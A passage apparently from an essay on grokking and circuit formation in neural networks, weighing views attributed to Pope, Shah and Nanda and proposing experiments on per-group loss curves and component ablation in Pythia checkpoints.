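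Pope (2022) argued in *Hypothesis* that gradient descent favours general circuits because more training examples reinforce them, and that shallow circuits gradually merge into more general ones. Rohin Shah replied in a comment that this is probably how most networks learn, and that it explains their smooth loss curves. He thinks grokking is peculiar to toy tasks that have "only two solutions", memorising and the true rule, with nothing useful in between.

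Sparse parity fits this description well, since knowing two of the three relevant inputs doesn't help predict the answer. Modular addition fits it less well, because a network can choose among many sets of frequencies, and even one frequency gives some evidence about the answer.

In a later review of the post by Nanda and Lieberum, Nanda called grokking a "fragile and transitionary state" that can mislead people about how language models learn. Nanda took grokking as a hint that individual circuits may form suddenly, but wanted much more evidence from real models. An ability such as reasoning might be a mixture of many circuits, each with its own transition, and would then never appear all at once. Nanda also thought the Fourier methods were of little use for real models, but hoped they would matter for how language models add. The studies of GPT-J and the other models have since shown that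 they do.

The usual reply to Shah's argument from smooth curves is that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small transitions. Minniti and colleagues show that this is possible in parity tasks. They also cite Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that did not show in the average. Nanda's caution is compatible with this reply, because it concerns the sudden arrival of whole abilities and does not address how single circuits form.

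One way to tell gradual merging from many small transitions is to measure the loss separately on small groups of examples. If the smooth curve is a sum of transitions, the curves for well-chosen groups should be much steeper than the average and drop at different times. If circuits merge gradually, the curves should stay smooth however small the groups are. Researchers would have to choose the groups in one training run and test them in another, because a search for steep curves will always find some by chance. They should also measure loss instead of accuracy, since accuracy can jump while the circuit grows steadily.

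Researchers could test whether learning is all or nothing by shrinking one component partway through training and then continuing to train. The component should grow back unless learning has a threshold and the component has become small enough to die out. Steep learning curves alone would not settle the question, because a two-factor mode also rises quickly once it gets going.

The waves in language-model arithmetic are good candidates for this test because their periods are known in advance. Copies of Pythia from many stages of training are public, so researchers could measure the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 at each stage, shrink one of them, and resume training.
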